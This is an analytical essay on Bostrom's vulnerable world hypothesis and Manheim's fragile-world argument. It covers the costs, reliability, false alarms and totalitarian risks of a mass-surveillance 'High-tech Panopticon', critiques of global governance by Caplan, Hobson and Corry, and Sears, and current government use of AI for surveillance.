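David Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that civilization could collapse even if the urn contains no black ball. White and grey balls may be enough, because each useful technology makes people depend on more systems, and the systems depend on one another. He proposes that if development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock large enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

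His simplest model is a system that fails if any of its parts fails. If part *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ*, independently of the others, the system fails with probability 1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *Fₙ*). With 100 parts that each have a 1% chance of failing, the system has about a 63% chance of failing. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellites, specialized chips and software on distant servers, and many farms can lose the same service on the same day.

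Shared dependence can be hard to see. Car makers had tried to make their supply chains safer, but after the 2011 tsunami they discovered that their different suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory in Japan. Companies also have too little reason to fix such problems. A firm can lose no more than its existence, while its failure may damage many others, so it will spend less on reliability than society wants. Manheim thinks moderate spending can even make things worse, because a system that rarely fails has time to grow more complex before it fails.

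Manheim's argument depends on several assumptions, and he says that it fails if any one of them is false. Efficiency must continue to take priority over robustness in at least one critical system, economic growth must not make resources so abundant that backups become easy to afford, and weaknesses must stay hard to find. For civilization to collapse, a return to simpler technology must also be impossible, and failures must spread or happen together. Manheim points out that computer networks are resilient because engineers designed them to be. His examples show that hidden dependence can stop production across an industry, which is much less severe than the collapse of civilization. Still, other researchers support the general direction of his argument. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the risk of global catastrophe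 comes from hazards and weaknesses that arise within the world's interconnected systems.

If Manheim is right, restricting some technologies could help, and so could global governance, for instance by requiring spare capacity that no company would pay for on its own. Preventive policing would not help, since nobody needs to intend any harm. He recommends more investment in technologies that make systems resilient.

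His reasoning also creates a problem for any centralized protection. A worldwide monitoring system would be the kind of shared component that worries him, because one software flaw or one corrupt group of officials could disable it everywhere at once. Separate national systems would be less likely to fail together, but an attacker would need to find only the weakest one.

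## Policing everyone in advance: the High-tech Panopticon

Police forces mostly respond to crimes or follow people they already suspect. Neither method would work against someone unknown to the police who could kill millions of people at the first attempt. To stop that person, a state would have to notice the preparations in time, and since it couldn't know who would make them, it would have to watch everybody. Bostrom illustrates this by sketching a system he calls the High-tech Panopticon. The original Panopticon was a prison designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in the late eighteenth century, in which prisoners could never tell whether a guard in the central tower was watching them.

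### From the tag to the arrest

In the sketch, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with microphones and multidirectional cameras. Bostrom presents it as a slightly more advanced successor to ankle tags, police body cameras, child trackers and mobile phones. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and audio. AI software uses hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to classify the wearer's activity in real time.

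When the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to one of several "patriot monitoring stations", huge offices that operate around the clock. A "freedom officer" there watches the video on several screens, listens through headphones and decides what to do. The officer can speak to the wearer through the tag to ask for an explanation or a better view, or can send an inspector, a rapid response unit or a drone. The police may arrest or otherwise punish the few who carry on after repeated warnings. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces and vehicles.

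The sketch includes some protection for the people under observation. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and name badges until an investigation needs them. Other AI programs and human supervisors watch everything the officers do. In a note, Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the reviewing. The system would send an anonymized clip to 100 randomly chosen people, who would have to watch it and vote on whether to investigate. The authorities would get the full feed if at least ten voted yes, so a plotter would have to fool more than 90 people. But if each reviewer had a 5% chance of wrongly voting yes, about 3% of innocent clips would go to the authorities.

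Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the full range of uses such a system could have. According to Futurism's *Big Brother*, he told a TED audience that mass surveillance and global governance carry "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". A commenter on the online essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics often misread Bostrom, and says he calls mass surveillance necessary only if one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions. That reading is a little too narrow, because Bostrom also writes that any general ability to cope with technologies of this kind would need worldwide surveillance in real time. But he describes only what protection would require, and leaves open whether it would be worth the downsides.

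How much the system could stop would depend on the technology, and preparations that are both slow and distinctive would be the easiest to stop. The bomb in "easy nukes" might take only minutes to assemble, which leaves little time to intervene, but few people have an innocent reason to arrange glass, metal and a battery in that way. A team making a pathogen might work for a year, which would give the software plenty of footage to analyze, but most of it would resemble ordinary biology.

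The High-tech Panopticon mainly addresses Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. Bostrom thinks it unnecessary for most Type-2b cases, where many small harms add up, because a state can fine polluters afterwards and can tolerate missing a few. He makes an exception for "runaway mob", in which a growing mob kills anyone who refuses to join it. For Type-2a, where states themselves have reasons to attack, he suspects that better domestic control could even make things worse. The bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

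### What it would cost

Bostrom says that if the cost of watching one person for a year fell to about $140, watching the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP. He doesn't estimate what the system would actually cost. The table compares the cost at $140 per person with output figures from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), assuming 7.7 billion people in 2019 and 8.2 billion now. The 2026 output figures are projections.

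| | 2019 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the system at $140 a person | $1.08 trillion | $1.15 trillion |
| World output at market exchange rates | $88.5 trillion | $126.3 trillion |
| Cost as a share of that output | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| World output at purchasing-power parity | $140.6 trillion | $222.8 trillion |
| Cost as a share of that output | 0.8% | 0.5% |

When the paper came out, the claim was true only at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for a dollar buying more in poorer countries. At market exchange rates, which matter more for imported equipment, the cost would have had to be below about $115 a person for the claim to hold. It now holds on both measures, partly because of inflation. American prices have risen by more than a quarter since 2019, and if the $140 rose with them, the share at market rates would again be slightly above 1%. Incomes also vary widely between countries.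 Where income is $1,000 a person, $140 is 14% of it, so richer countries would have to pay much of the cost.

Recent AI prices allow a rough check on one part of the cost. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates the cost of having AI models analyze footage from all 100 million security cameras in the United States. He assumes one frame every ten seconds, 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process text and images) per frame, and a price of ten cents per million tokens. The annual cost comes to about $315 per camera, or roughly $30 billion in total.

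At the same rate, one camera on every person in the world would cost $2.6 trillion a year, or about 2% of world output at market exchange rates, not counting tags, data transmission or officers. One frame every ten seconds is also too slow to follow someone's hands, and one frame a second would cost ten times as much. But Patel says that a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. If this continued, one frame a second would cost about $32 a person after two years. The software therefore looks too expensive for Bostrom's budget today but may soon fit within it.

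Human reviewers are affordable only if the software rarely flags anyone. If it flags each person once a month and an officer spends five minutes on each flag, the world needs about 4.6 million officers working 1,800 hours a year. At $20,000 a year each, they add $11 to the annual cost of watching one person. If the software flags each person once a day instead, the world needs nearly 140 million officers, who add almost $340 per person, more than twice the entire budget.

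Bostrom thinks that at $140 a person the system would probably save money even if it prevented no catastrophe, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. This may well be right, but it assumes that the state uses the system against ordinary crime. His argument from the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns. To get the savings, a government would have to go much further, and it would have a financial reason to do so from the first day.

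### How often it could fail

Policing might have to be far more reliable against a black ball than against murder, where stopping 99% of attempts would be extraordinarily good. Suppose that 100 people or groups make independent attempts every year, and that a single success would devastate civilization. If the system stops each attempt with probability *p*, the chance of stopping them all is *p*¹⁰⁰. At 99% reliability, that chance is only 37%. For a 99% chance of getting through the year, *p* must be about 0.9999, which means missing only one attempt in 10,000.

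Even a 99% chance of surviving each year gives civilization only about a 37% chance, again, of surviving a century (0.99^100). To have a 99% chance of surviving the century, it would have to stop all but one in a million attempts.

Both assumptions are open to doubt. The number of attempts might be much lower than 100, because even people willing to die may not try if they expect to fail, and a good surveillance system would make most plots look hopeless. The attempts would also not be independent, because a plotter who found a blind spot could tell others about it.

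Weaker weapons would leave more room for error. In "easy nukes", each attacker can destroy one city. Suppose that in one year the system faces attacks from all 8,000 undeterrable people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual and stops 99% of them. The remaining 80 attackers would destroy 80 cities, which would be among the worst disasters in history but would probably fall short of what Bostrom means by devastation. The system could be good enough for one Type-1 vulnerability and far too unreliable for another. Bostrom gives no figure for its reliability.

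### How many innocent people it would flag

Making the software more sensitive would miss fewer plotters but raise more false alarms. Suppose it screens 8 billion people once, finds all 8,000 plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would then flag about 800,000 innocent people, or 100 for every plotter.

Bostrom predicts that after "easy nukes" had ruined a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter if this prevented another attack. He also describes a policy of jailing anyone who seems to have more than a 1% chance of attempting to destroy a city. At exactly 1%, 99 out of every 100 prisoners would be innocent. He is predicting what frightened societies might do, and doesn't say that they would be right to do it.

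The ratio depends heavily on how many plotters there are. If only eight of the 8,000 had the skill and means to act, and the software looked for just those eight, the same error rate would flag 100,000 innocent people for each of them. The number of false alarms also depends on how often the software checks each person, and the freedom tag would check all day long. If every innocent person faced a fresh one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, about 290 million of them would be flagged at least once in a year.

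For most of them, the result might be only a short conversation with an officer. Bostrom mentions other ways to reduce the harm. A state could merely keep people under weak suspicion away from dangerous equipment and materials, or require tags only for people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern". At his price per tag, covering 800,000 people would cost $112 million a year. But a list can't include plotters whom nobody suspects, and they were the reason for watching everyone.

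### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom argues that waiting to accept the surveillance until a black ball appears might be too late. A system like the Panopticon would take many years to build and make reliable, and more time to win political support, but there might be only days or hours of warning. He imagines that a leading biology laboratory published an article last week, and that a popular blogger is now posting an explanation of how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. A warning also might not persuade people. The ruin of several cities would persuade them, but some vulnerabilities might give no such clear sign before the disaster.

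Bostrom therefore considers building the capacity for preventive policing in advance and leaving most of it unused. States could then stop almost anyone, even if they rarely used that power, so civilization would already have left one part of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

The danger of a standby system is turnkey totalitarianism, in which a later ruler finds a system of oppression already built and only has to switch it on. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined compulsory cameras in every home that police could activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years. But the cameras would still be there when somebody came to power who wanted to use them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence.

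Bostrom describes how such a system could itself contribute to a vulnerability. Rulers who would kill much of their own population to keep power usually hold back because doing so would cause a revolt and wreck the economy. An AI police force that could put down any resistance and robots that could replace workers would remove both restraints. He adds that the same machines would probably weaken the motive, since a ruler with an invincible police force and a rich automated economy would have little to gain from mass murder.

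He has two replies to the general worry. A careful project begun in a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by forestalling a worse one that a government would otherwise rush through in a crisis. Even if the project increased that risk, the protection might be worth it. Nobody knows the real numbers, but suppose there is a 10% chance of a black ball that only this system could stop, and the system has an even chance of stopping it. If lasting tyranny would be as bad as devastation, building the system is worth up to five extra percentage points of risk of tyranny.

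The first reply works only if the government in the crisis keeps the safeguards it inherits, but a frightened government could drop them and keep the cameras. Leaving the system switched off until a crisis protects liberty, but its first real test could then be the emergency. Engineers can't easily show that a system misses only one attempt in 10,000 if it has never run at full strength, and Bostrom notes that flaws may come to light only after a period of normal operation.

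### Governments and AI monitoring today

Bostrom also thinks societies could drift into near-total surveillance without deliberately choosing it. Advertisers want data, parents and voters want protection from crime, and authoritarian governments want to suppress their opponents. Each step might seem convenient, until the Panopticon was only "one more turn of the screw" away.

There is some evidence of such a drift. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) cites research by Steven Feldstein, who found AI surveillance in every major region of the world, in both closed autocracies and advanced democracies. Ethical and legal rules had not kept pace with it. Since then, AI models have made surveillance data much easier to use. David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told The Hill in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance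 fears* (2026) that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be impractical but is now trivial.

Patel makes a similar point about manpower. No agency has enough staff to watch every camera, read every message and compare every payment, and this has protected people even where the law did not. He says that Americans have no constitutional protection for data that they share with banks, phone companies and email providers, and that the government can buy such data in bulk without a warrant. (This is slightly too sweeping, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant for phone location records.)

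The American military's dispute with the AI company Anthropic was partly about these uses. According to a Hoover Institution discussion, the Department of Defense renewed its contract with the company in summer 2025, for up to $200 million, on terms that ruled out domestic mass surveillance. The department, by then renamed the Department of War, later wanted to use the models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions, and the department declared the company a supply chain risk, Patel writes. The company lost its government contract over the dispute, which also led to a legal battle, The Hill reports.

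None of this shows that the department was carrying out mass surveillance, which it said the law already forbade. Patel thinks it would be naive to rely on that assurance. After 2001, the National Security Agency collected practically every American phone record under a law that allowed it to collect records "relevant" to an investigation, and a secret court approved this. He also expects the refusal of a few companies to matter less by 2028, when the government could use freely available models instead.

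These developments weaken the case for building a standby system at least a little, because if ordinary technology is already giving states much of this capacity, the preparation would take less time than Bostrom assumed in 2019. The same developments make safeguards more urgent, whether or not black balls exist.

### Limiting what the watchers can learn

Bostrom suggests structured transparency as a safeguard. Several independent parties would share control of the system, and all of them would have to give permission before it could operate. Each decision-maker would see only the information needed for a legitimate purpose, with names and other details removed where possible. He thinks clever institutional design, machine learning and cryptography might produce a system that does its official job very well and is "somewhat resistant" to other uses.

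Some of the technology for surveillance that protects privacy already exists. To find out which phones were near several crime scenes, police would normally collect the numbers of everyone nearby. The computer scientists Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford developed a way to compare such lists in encrypted form, so that investigators learn only the numbers that appear on all of them. This works because the police can specify exactly what they are looking for, which would not be possible in a search for unknown ways of destroying cities.

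Requiring several permissions can also keep the system from starting when it is needed. Suppose five institutions each hold part of the key, and each has a 10% chance of being corrupt. If all five must agree, the chance that they all abuse the system together is one in 100,000. But if each also has a 10% chance of refusing or being out of reach in a real emergency, the system fails to start 41% of the time. If any three are enough, both risks are just under 1%, which is a much better compromise. These figures hold only if the institutions are independent. If one government appoints the heads of all five, it may be able to corrupt them together.

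Nielsen proposes a more ambitious goal, "provably beneficial surveillance". He asks whether people could design a system that suppresses catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's. By "provable" he means very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. He thinks provably safe AI helps only if good actors build the AI, and he offers surveillance as a counterpart that could also catch bad actors.

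He is optimistic because existing surveillance agencies are so poorly designed from the public's point of view. They have little outside supervision, seldom divide work among groups with different motives, and often face no effective competition. Fixing any of these problems would help. He is also surprised at how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, since Apple knows far more about him than the East German secret police knew about most citizens. He doesn't recommend any of them as a model, but he wants to know what has restrained them.

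One of his examples is the messaging app Signal, whose designers put users first. Signal is not a very good guide here, because it protects its users largely by being unable to read their messages. A system that has to spot preparations for an attack can't protect people that way.

Neither Bostrom nor Nielsen has shown that such a system is possible. Bostrom says that whether it would work in practice needs further study, and Nielsen says that designing it would take extensive work that he has not done. Nobody has yet specified which liberties the guarantee would cover, or demonstrated a system that both catches rare plots and resists abuse. Even if cryptography prevented officials from reading a file, a government with an army could still order everyone to wear a different tag.

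### Insiders, conformity and rights

The people who run the surveillance are also a risk. Bostrom points out that the state would not need to break encryption, because a freedom tag records what people type and what appears on their screens. It would also record their passwords. A corrupt officer could blackmail or impersonate people, perhaps including the staff of a weapons laboratory. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, we should expect four or five among the 4.6 million officers, and more if such people seek out the job. Random assignment of cases and the 100-citizen jury would make it hard for any one officer to protect an accomplice. These measures would do much less to prevent abuse by the people who write the software or decide what counts as suspicious.

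Automation reduces the number of human reviewers who can misuse the footage. But it also makes repression easier, because repression has always needed many people to carry it out, and they sometimes refuse orders that obedient software would follow. Patel mentions the East German border guards who did not shoot when crowds came to the Berlin Wall in 1989.

Even without corrupt insiders, the system could change how people behave. Bostrom accepts that people may become guarded and conventional if they believe everything they do is recorded. Those with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives would lose the protection of anonymity, and a majority could impose its views on everyone. The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that new ideas often develop best away from an audience, so constant observation can harm thought as well as speech. Keeping the system on standby might not prevent this, because people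 who can't tell whether they are being watched, like Bentham's prisoners, have a reason to act as though they always are.

Bostrom replies that surveillance could also increase trust. If people had less to fear from strangers, they might cooperate and trade in ways that are too risky now, and lighter punishments might be enough to deter crime. This is plausible for crimes such as robbery, but much less so for political dissent, where people fear the state. That fear is a particularly serious problem because the system would depend on dissenters and journalists to expose its failures.

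Some critics would reject this weighing of harms and benefits altogether. They would say that people who have given no grounds for suspicion have a right not to be constantly watched, and that innocent people have a right not to be imprisoned, even if violating these rights would make everyone safer on average. Jailing a hundred innocent people for each plotter is the clearest case, because the state would knowingly punish people who had done nothing.

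Defenders can answer that the victims of an attack have rights too, and that many philosophers who believe in rights allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake. Bostrom set his threshold of devastation partly with these exceptions in mind.

The exception is easiest to defend when the danger is definite. After several cities have been destroyed, requiring everyone to wear a tag might be a tragic necessity. A standby system would take away some privacy now to guard against a technology that may not exist, and nobody can say how likely it is. Someone could consistently accept the tags in an emergency and still object to preparing the system beforehand, even knowing that waiting might leave too little time to set it up.

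### The Ye Wenjie effect

Ćirković raises a different problem, that repression may create the people the system is supposed to stop. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, Ye, a young astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death, and the authorities brand her a traitor and send her to a labour brigade. Years later, at a secret military base, she receives a radio message from another world warning humanity not to answer. By then she despises humankind, so she answers and invites an invasion.

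On this view, totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. Its followers can come to revel in destruction, and its victims can lose their empathy and turn against the world. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which governments gradually strengthen surveillance, society becomes more totalitarian, more people join the residual, and the greater danger seems to justify still more surveillance.

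His evidence for this is thin. He uses the novel as a scenario and refers to scholarship on totalitarian ideology, but gives no estimate of how many would-be mass killers began as victims or followers of such regimes. The novel's second conspirator is an American billionaire motivated by radical environmentalism. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo underground, developed in a democracy.

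Even if the effect is real, its importance depends on how well the surveillance works. If the system stops only half of all attempts, doubling the residual cancels the benefit, but if it stops 99.9% of them, the residual would have to grow a thousandfold to do so. The vicious circle is therefore most dangerous when a system is oppressive enough to make enemies but not reliable enough to stop them. A real system might spend years in that condition while engineers improved it.

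Ćirković recommends deradicalization, and he hopes it would work especially well on people who became radical by opposing tyranny, since their opposition suggests that they still have moral convictions to appeal to. In a note, he defends Bostrom against what he considers a misunderstanding by two other critics, Hobson and Corry, and says that the measures Bostrom describes would increase the potential for totalitarianism in proportion to the threat. He concedes that something like the Panopticon could turn out to be necessary if humanity is unlucky enough.

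## Global governance able to overrule states

A government would control even a perfect surveillance system, so the system could stop a citizen from building a bomb but not a head of state from ordering a nuclear attack. Bostrom therefore adds global governance that can hold states to an agreement, including states that would prefer not to sign it.

### Why domestic policing does not restrain states

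In the "safe first strike" scenario, whichever nuclear power attacks first survives more or less unharmed. Suppose a country that attacks first loses 10% of its people to fallout and economic collapse, while a country that is attacked first loses all of them. If a government thinks there is more than a 10% chance that its rival will strike, it loses fewer people on average by striking first. The rival can do the same calculation, so the more one side fears an attack, the more reason the other has to fear one. This incentive exists however well each government can watch its own citizens.

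Better control at home may have made past wars bloodier, but Bostrom thinks it could also make it easier for a state to prove that it is keeping an arms treaty, because the state could monitor everything within its borders. He finds it equally plausible, though, that the overall effect would be harmful unless the world also had a reliable way to settle international disputes.

A global authority could change states' incentives to attack. It could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and inspect as intrusively as necessary to make sure nobody rebuilt them. It could also keep an arsenal of its own, so that a state that secretly rearmed would still face a stronger opponent. Bostrom calls the solution "trivial" once effective global governance exists. That is fair, but creating that governance then becomes the whole difficulty. He expects that similar incentives to attack could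 come from biological weapons, swarms of killer drones, artificial intelligence or atomically precise manufacturing. Some of these would probably be much harder to inspect than missile silos.

### The state that refuses

Global governance also matters for some Type-1 vulnerabilities. Suppose that one malicious person could start a pandemic that kills billions, and that every government except one has a surveillance system that never fails. The exception is a country of 10 million people. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, about ten people in that country would be willing to release the pathogen, and others could move there to do it.

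It would be hard to get every state to cooperate. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99% chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them would cooperate would be about 14%. For that chance to reach 90%, each state would need about a 99.95% chance of cooperating.

With other dangers, a few states' refusal to cooperate would do less harm. In "easy nukes", ten bombers could destroy ten cities, which is far short of civilizational devastation. A country that produces 0.1% of the world's greenhouse gases could also ignore a climate treaty without much direct effect, though the treaty might collapse if larger countries did the same.

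Bostrom writes that a state that refused to adopt safeguards against the pathogen, perhaps because it valued personal freedom too highly or because its constitution protected privacy, would be "a delinquent member of the international community". Even if its institutions worked admirably in every other way, he considers it comparable to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

Bostrom is right that a state that refuses to take preventive measures can be as dangerous as a failed state, because a pandemic kills just as many people whether the government where it began was unable or unwilling to prevent it. But unlike a failed state, the refusing state still controls its territory, and it has decided, perhaps by a free vote, to respect its citizens' rights. Governments have also used the idea of a failed state to justify military intervention. Bostrom says only that other states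 would have grounds for complaint, but he also says that even one refusal would be unacceptable, so other states would probably do more than complain.

Bostrom requires near-perfect prevention, but he allows for mechanisms other than surveillance if they work as well. He suggests elsewhere that a few closely monitored companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody else would need a synthesis machine. If this were enough to stop the pathogen, a state that refused to watch everyone could still comply.

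A state might also refuse because it doubts that the danger is real. The evidence could be too dangerous to publish, since it might explain how to make the weapon. If the authority then asked a parliament to suspend constitutional rights based on secret evidence, a reasonable parliament might refuse.

### Which powers the argument supports

According to Bostrom, the hypothesis gives a reason to want global institutions that can prevent wars between great powers and stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction. They should also be able to regulate races to develop potential black balls, regulate the use of the resulting technology, and manage the worst commons problems, such as a much more severe form of global warming. In all these cases, failure to coordinate would mean devastation.

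The argument gives no reason to make states cooperate on anything else. Bostrom thinks global governance might also prevent smaller wars, promote trade, reduce military spending and increase help for the poor, but these are separate reasons for it, and someone could reject them all and still accept the hypothesis.

The power to regulate potential black balls could be very broad in practice. An authority that decides which technologies might be black balls would also decide which laboratories may operate and what they may study. If it has to make sure that each state polices its citizens, it would also need access to national police systems, or at least a way to test them, because a state could otherwise exempt the staff of its own weapons programme from surveillance.

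Bostrom concedes in a note that the two remedies could interfere with each other or even make the world more vulnerable. For example, global coordination might make effective national policing less likely. Leaders with powerful surveillance might also be more prone to foolish decisions, such as using a technology with a hidden risk of disaster.

### Order imposed by a superpower

As far as the hypothesis goes, a sufficiently dominant superpower could serve in place of an international institution. Bostrom notes that it might impose a protective scheme faster than states could negotiate one. He adds that if a state had that much power, the world would presumably already have a weak or latent form of global governance.

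Bostrom says only that this would be sufficient, and he doesn't recommend it. But any state that wanted to dominate the world could use the argument to justify doing so.

The rise to dominance could also be extremely dangerous, because rivals that see one state about to become unbeatable have a reason to attack while they still can. That kind of incentive creates a Type-2a vulnerability. Dominance also might not last until the emergency arrives. Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to force the Soviet Union to accept international control, but the monopoly lasted only four years. If a superpower did stay dominant, nobody could stop it from developing a black ball itself.

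### Waiting for a warning

Bostrom doubts that the world could wait until somebody discovers a black ball and build the necessary institutions then. His main evidence is the history of nuclear weapons. During the Cold War both superpowers knew that an accident or a crisis could destroy them. Giving up most of their weapons would have greatly reduced the danger and saved the world over $10 trillion. Yet the number of warheads rose to 70,000 in 1986, and the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, was never adopted.

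Bostrom considers the reply that the risk of nuclear war was too small to make governments act. Estimates of that risk vary widely. President Kennedy thought the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. Lundgren put the chance of getting through the Cold War without a nuclear war at less than 50%, while Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the risk had always been very low. A 50% chance of avoiding war over 40 years would mean a risk of about 1.7% a year. Kennedy's estimate was much higher, but the crisis led only to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests the following year. This suggests that even leaders who believe a danger is very large may not manage to remove it.

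Bostrom is a little harsh in calling disarmament "limited". The world now has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, over 80% fewer than at the peak, and states made these cuts without any authority above them. But most of the cuts came as the Cold War ended or afterward, when they were easiest to agree on, and the remaining weapons could still devastate civilization.

The Montreal Protocol is the main contrary case. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons could damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit them in 1987, two years after scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, so countries that refused to join faced a penalty even without a world government.

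The Montreal Protocol's success depended on favourable conditions. A fairly small number of companies made the chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and a country that gave them up did not expose itself to attack by one that kept them. Nuclear disarmament has none of these advantages, and a black ball might lack them too. As Bostrom points out, a technology more dangerous than nuclear weapons would give governments a stronger reason to cooperate but might also give each of them a stronger reason to cheat.

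Even successful cooperation takes time. States have to understand the problem, negotiate, overcome opposition at home and set up institutions. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. The danger might become obvious only shortly before it is too late, or never become obvious to everyone, because people deny it or because explaining it would reveal how to cause it. Bostrom therefore favours using periods of relative peace to build better ways of resolving international disputes.

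This is a good argument for preparing early, but it doesn't show how much preparation is needed. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about ozone and the treaty. If a new danger allowed that much time, ordinary diplomacy might be enough. If it allowed only a few weeks, even a well-prepared treaty organization might fail. The timing argument is strongest for dangers in between, where existing institutions could act in time but new ones could not be set up quickly enough.

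### Caplan's warning about world government

Bostrom says a world government could be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or special interest captured it, political progress might stop for good, because the rulers might never allow an experiment that could reveal a better system. He also expects a global institution to be more remote from ordinary people than national governments are, so it might seem less legitimate to them and drift more easily from the public interest.

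In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, the economist Bryan Caplan developed this fear into an argument about why tyrannies end. In highlights posted on Econlib (2005), he notes that the main totalitarian regimes were fairly short-lived. Hitler's was defeated militarily in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives.

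Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime can last only if it keeps finding new leaders who are as committed as the old ones. While free countries exist, the regime must expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall dangerously far behind its rivals, and what they see there demoralizes them. A world state would have no rivals to keep up with, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant of any alternative. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government.

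A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy adds that a small risk of a totalitarian takeover in any one period accumulates over decades and centuries. An annual risk of 0.1%, for example, becomes a risk of about 63% over a thousand years. No totalitarian movement has ever taken power in an advanced, long-established democracy, but most citizens of a world government would never have lived in such a democracy. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, by the law professor Ilya Somin (2017), argues that people harmed by a world government would have no other country to move to.

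The argument from accumulating risk also applies to a world without such a government. If the risk of nuclear war is 1.7% a year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 82%. But whether the world can recover also matters a great deal. Germany recovered from Hitler partly because other countries defeated him, and there would be no other countries to defeat a world state.

Outside rivals don't always bring a tyranny down. North Korea has passed power from father to son twice, despite having a rich and free neighbour that speaks the same language. Herb Kahler, a reader of Caplan's post, argued that rivals can even help despots, who use a foreign enemy as an excuse to take extraordinary powers. A world state would lack that excuse, but the vulnerable world hypothesis could provide another. If a few thousand unknown people might destroy civilization at any moment, rulers would have a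 permanent enemy at home.

Another reply is that lasting world tyranny requires several unlikely steps. According to the overview *Stable totalitarianism*, a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, by conquest or by taking control of a great power or a world government, and then entrench itself. This is reassuring today, but would be much less so under a world government, because capturing that government would complete the first step.

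A better defence is to limit the authority to controlling weapons. Independent states would still govern themselves in other matters, people could compare them and move between them, and a tyranny would still have free neighbours. Caplan's argument therefore has much less force against an agency that only prevents nuclear war than against one that makes every state watch its citizens, since the second agency would also have to close the places where dissidents could hide. But even the narrower agency would have to be strong enough to disarm a great power, and nobody has explained how to make it that strong and be sure of stopping it from doing more.

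### Whose security counts as humanity's

Other critics doubt that an authority could act for humanity at all. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, draw on the Copenhagen School's securitization theory, which holds that describing something as a threat to survival is a political act because it persuades people to accept exceptional measures. States have usually done this in their own name. Hobson and Corry fear that if states do it in the name of humanity, powerful ones will present their own interests as everyone's, and a "global security elite" will reinforce the existing international hierarchy.

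They point out that people who claimed to act for "humanity" or "civilization" have often excluded others as savages and used violence against them. Treating humanity as one endangered population can also hide the fact that some groups create or suffer far more of the danger than others.

Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct and close, from a risk, which concerns conditions that might make some future harm possible. If governments may take emergency measures against risks, they can take many more such measures. This is especially true of black balls, because an emergency over a technology whose nature and arrival date are unknown has no obvious end.

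Hobson and Corry go too far in presenting Bostrom as an advocate of such measures. But their main worry is how governments would use his argument, and his refusal to give an overall verdict doesn't prevent that. A stronger reply is that the present order is unequal. Nine nuclear-armed states impose a risk on all other countries, which have no vote on it. An institution in which weaker countries had real power could therefore be an improvement. This reply doesn't justify the superpower route, which is very close to what they fear.

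Steven Bernstein's *Existential security and the governance challenge* (2023), in the same issue of *Global Policy*, discusses the "antinomies", or contradictions, of treating survival as a security matter. Bostrom's case seems to involve such a contradiction. Fear of an emergency may be the only thing that could persuade states to give up power quickly. But protection against unknown technologies would have to be permanent, and emergencies also encourage governments to skip the debates, limits and appeals that would keep a permanent institution under control.

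### Restraint and resilience

Hobson and Corry were responding to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who offered a less centralized approach. In *Existential security* (2020), Sears argues that security policy should focus on protecting humankind rather than the state or the individual. He thinks applying national security ideas to dangers of this size could make them worse. In an arms race, for example, each state buys weapons to feel safer, and together they increase the danger to everyone.

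Sears relies on mutual restraint and resilience instead of a sovereign world authority, with states and global institutions sharing the work over many generations. Restraint covers agreements not to build or use certain weapons. Resilience is the ability to withstand a disaster and recover from it. Sears also defines the danger more strictly than Bostrom does, counting only disasters at least as severe as the collapse of civilization.

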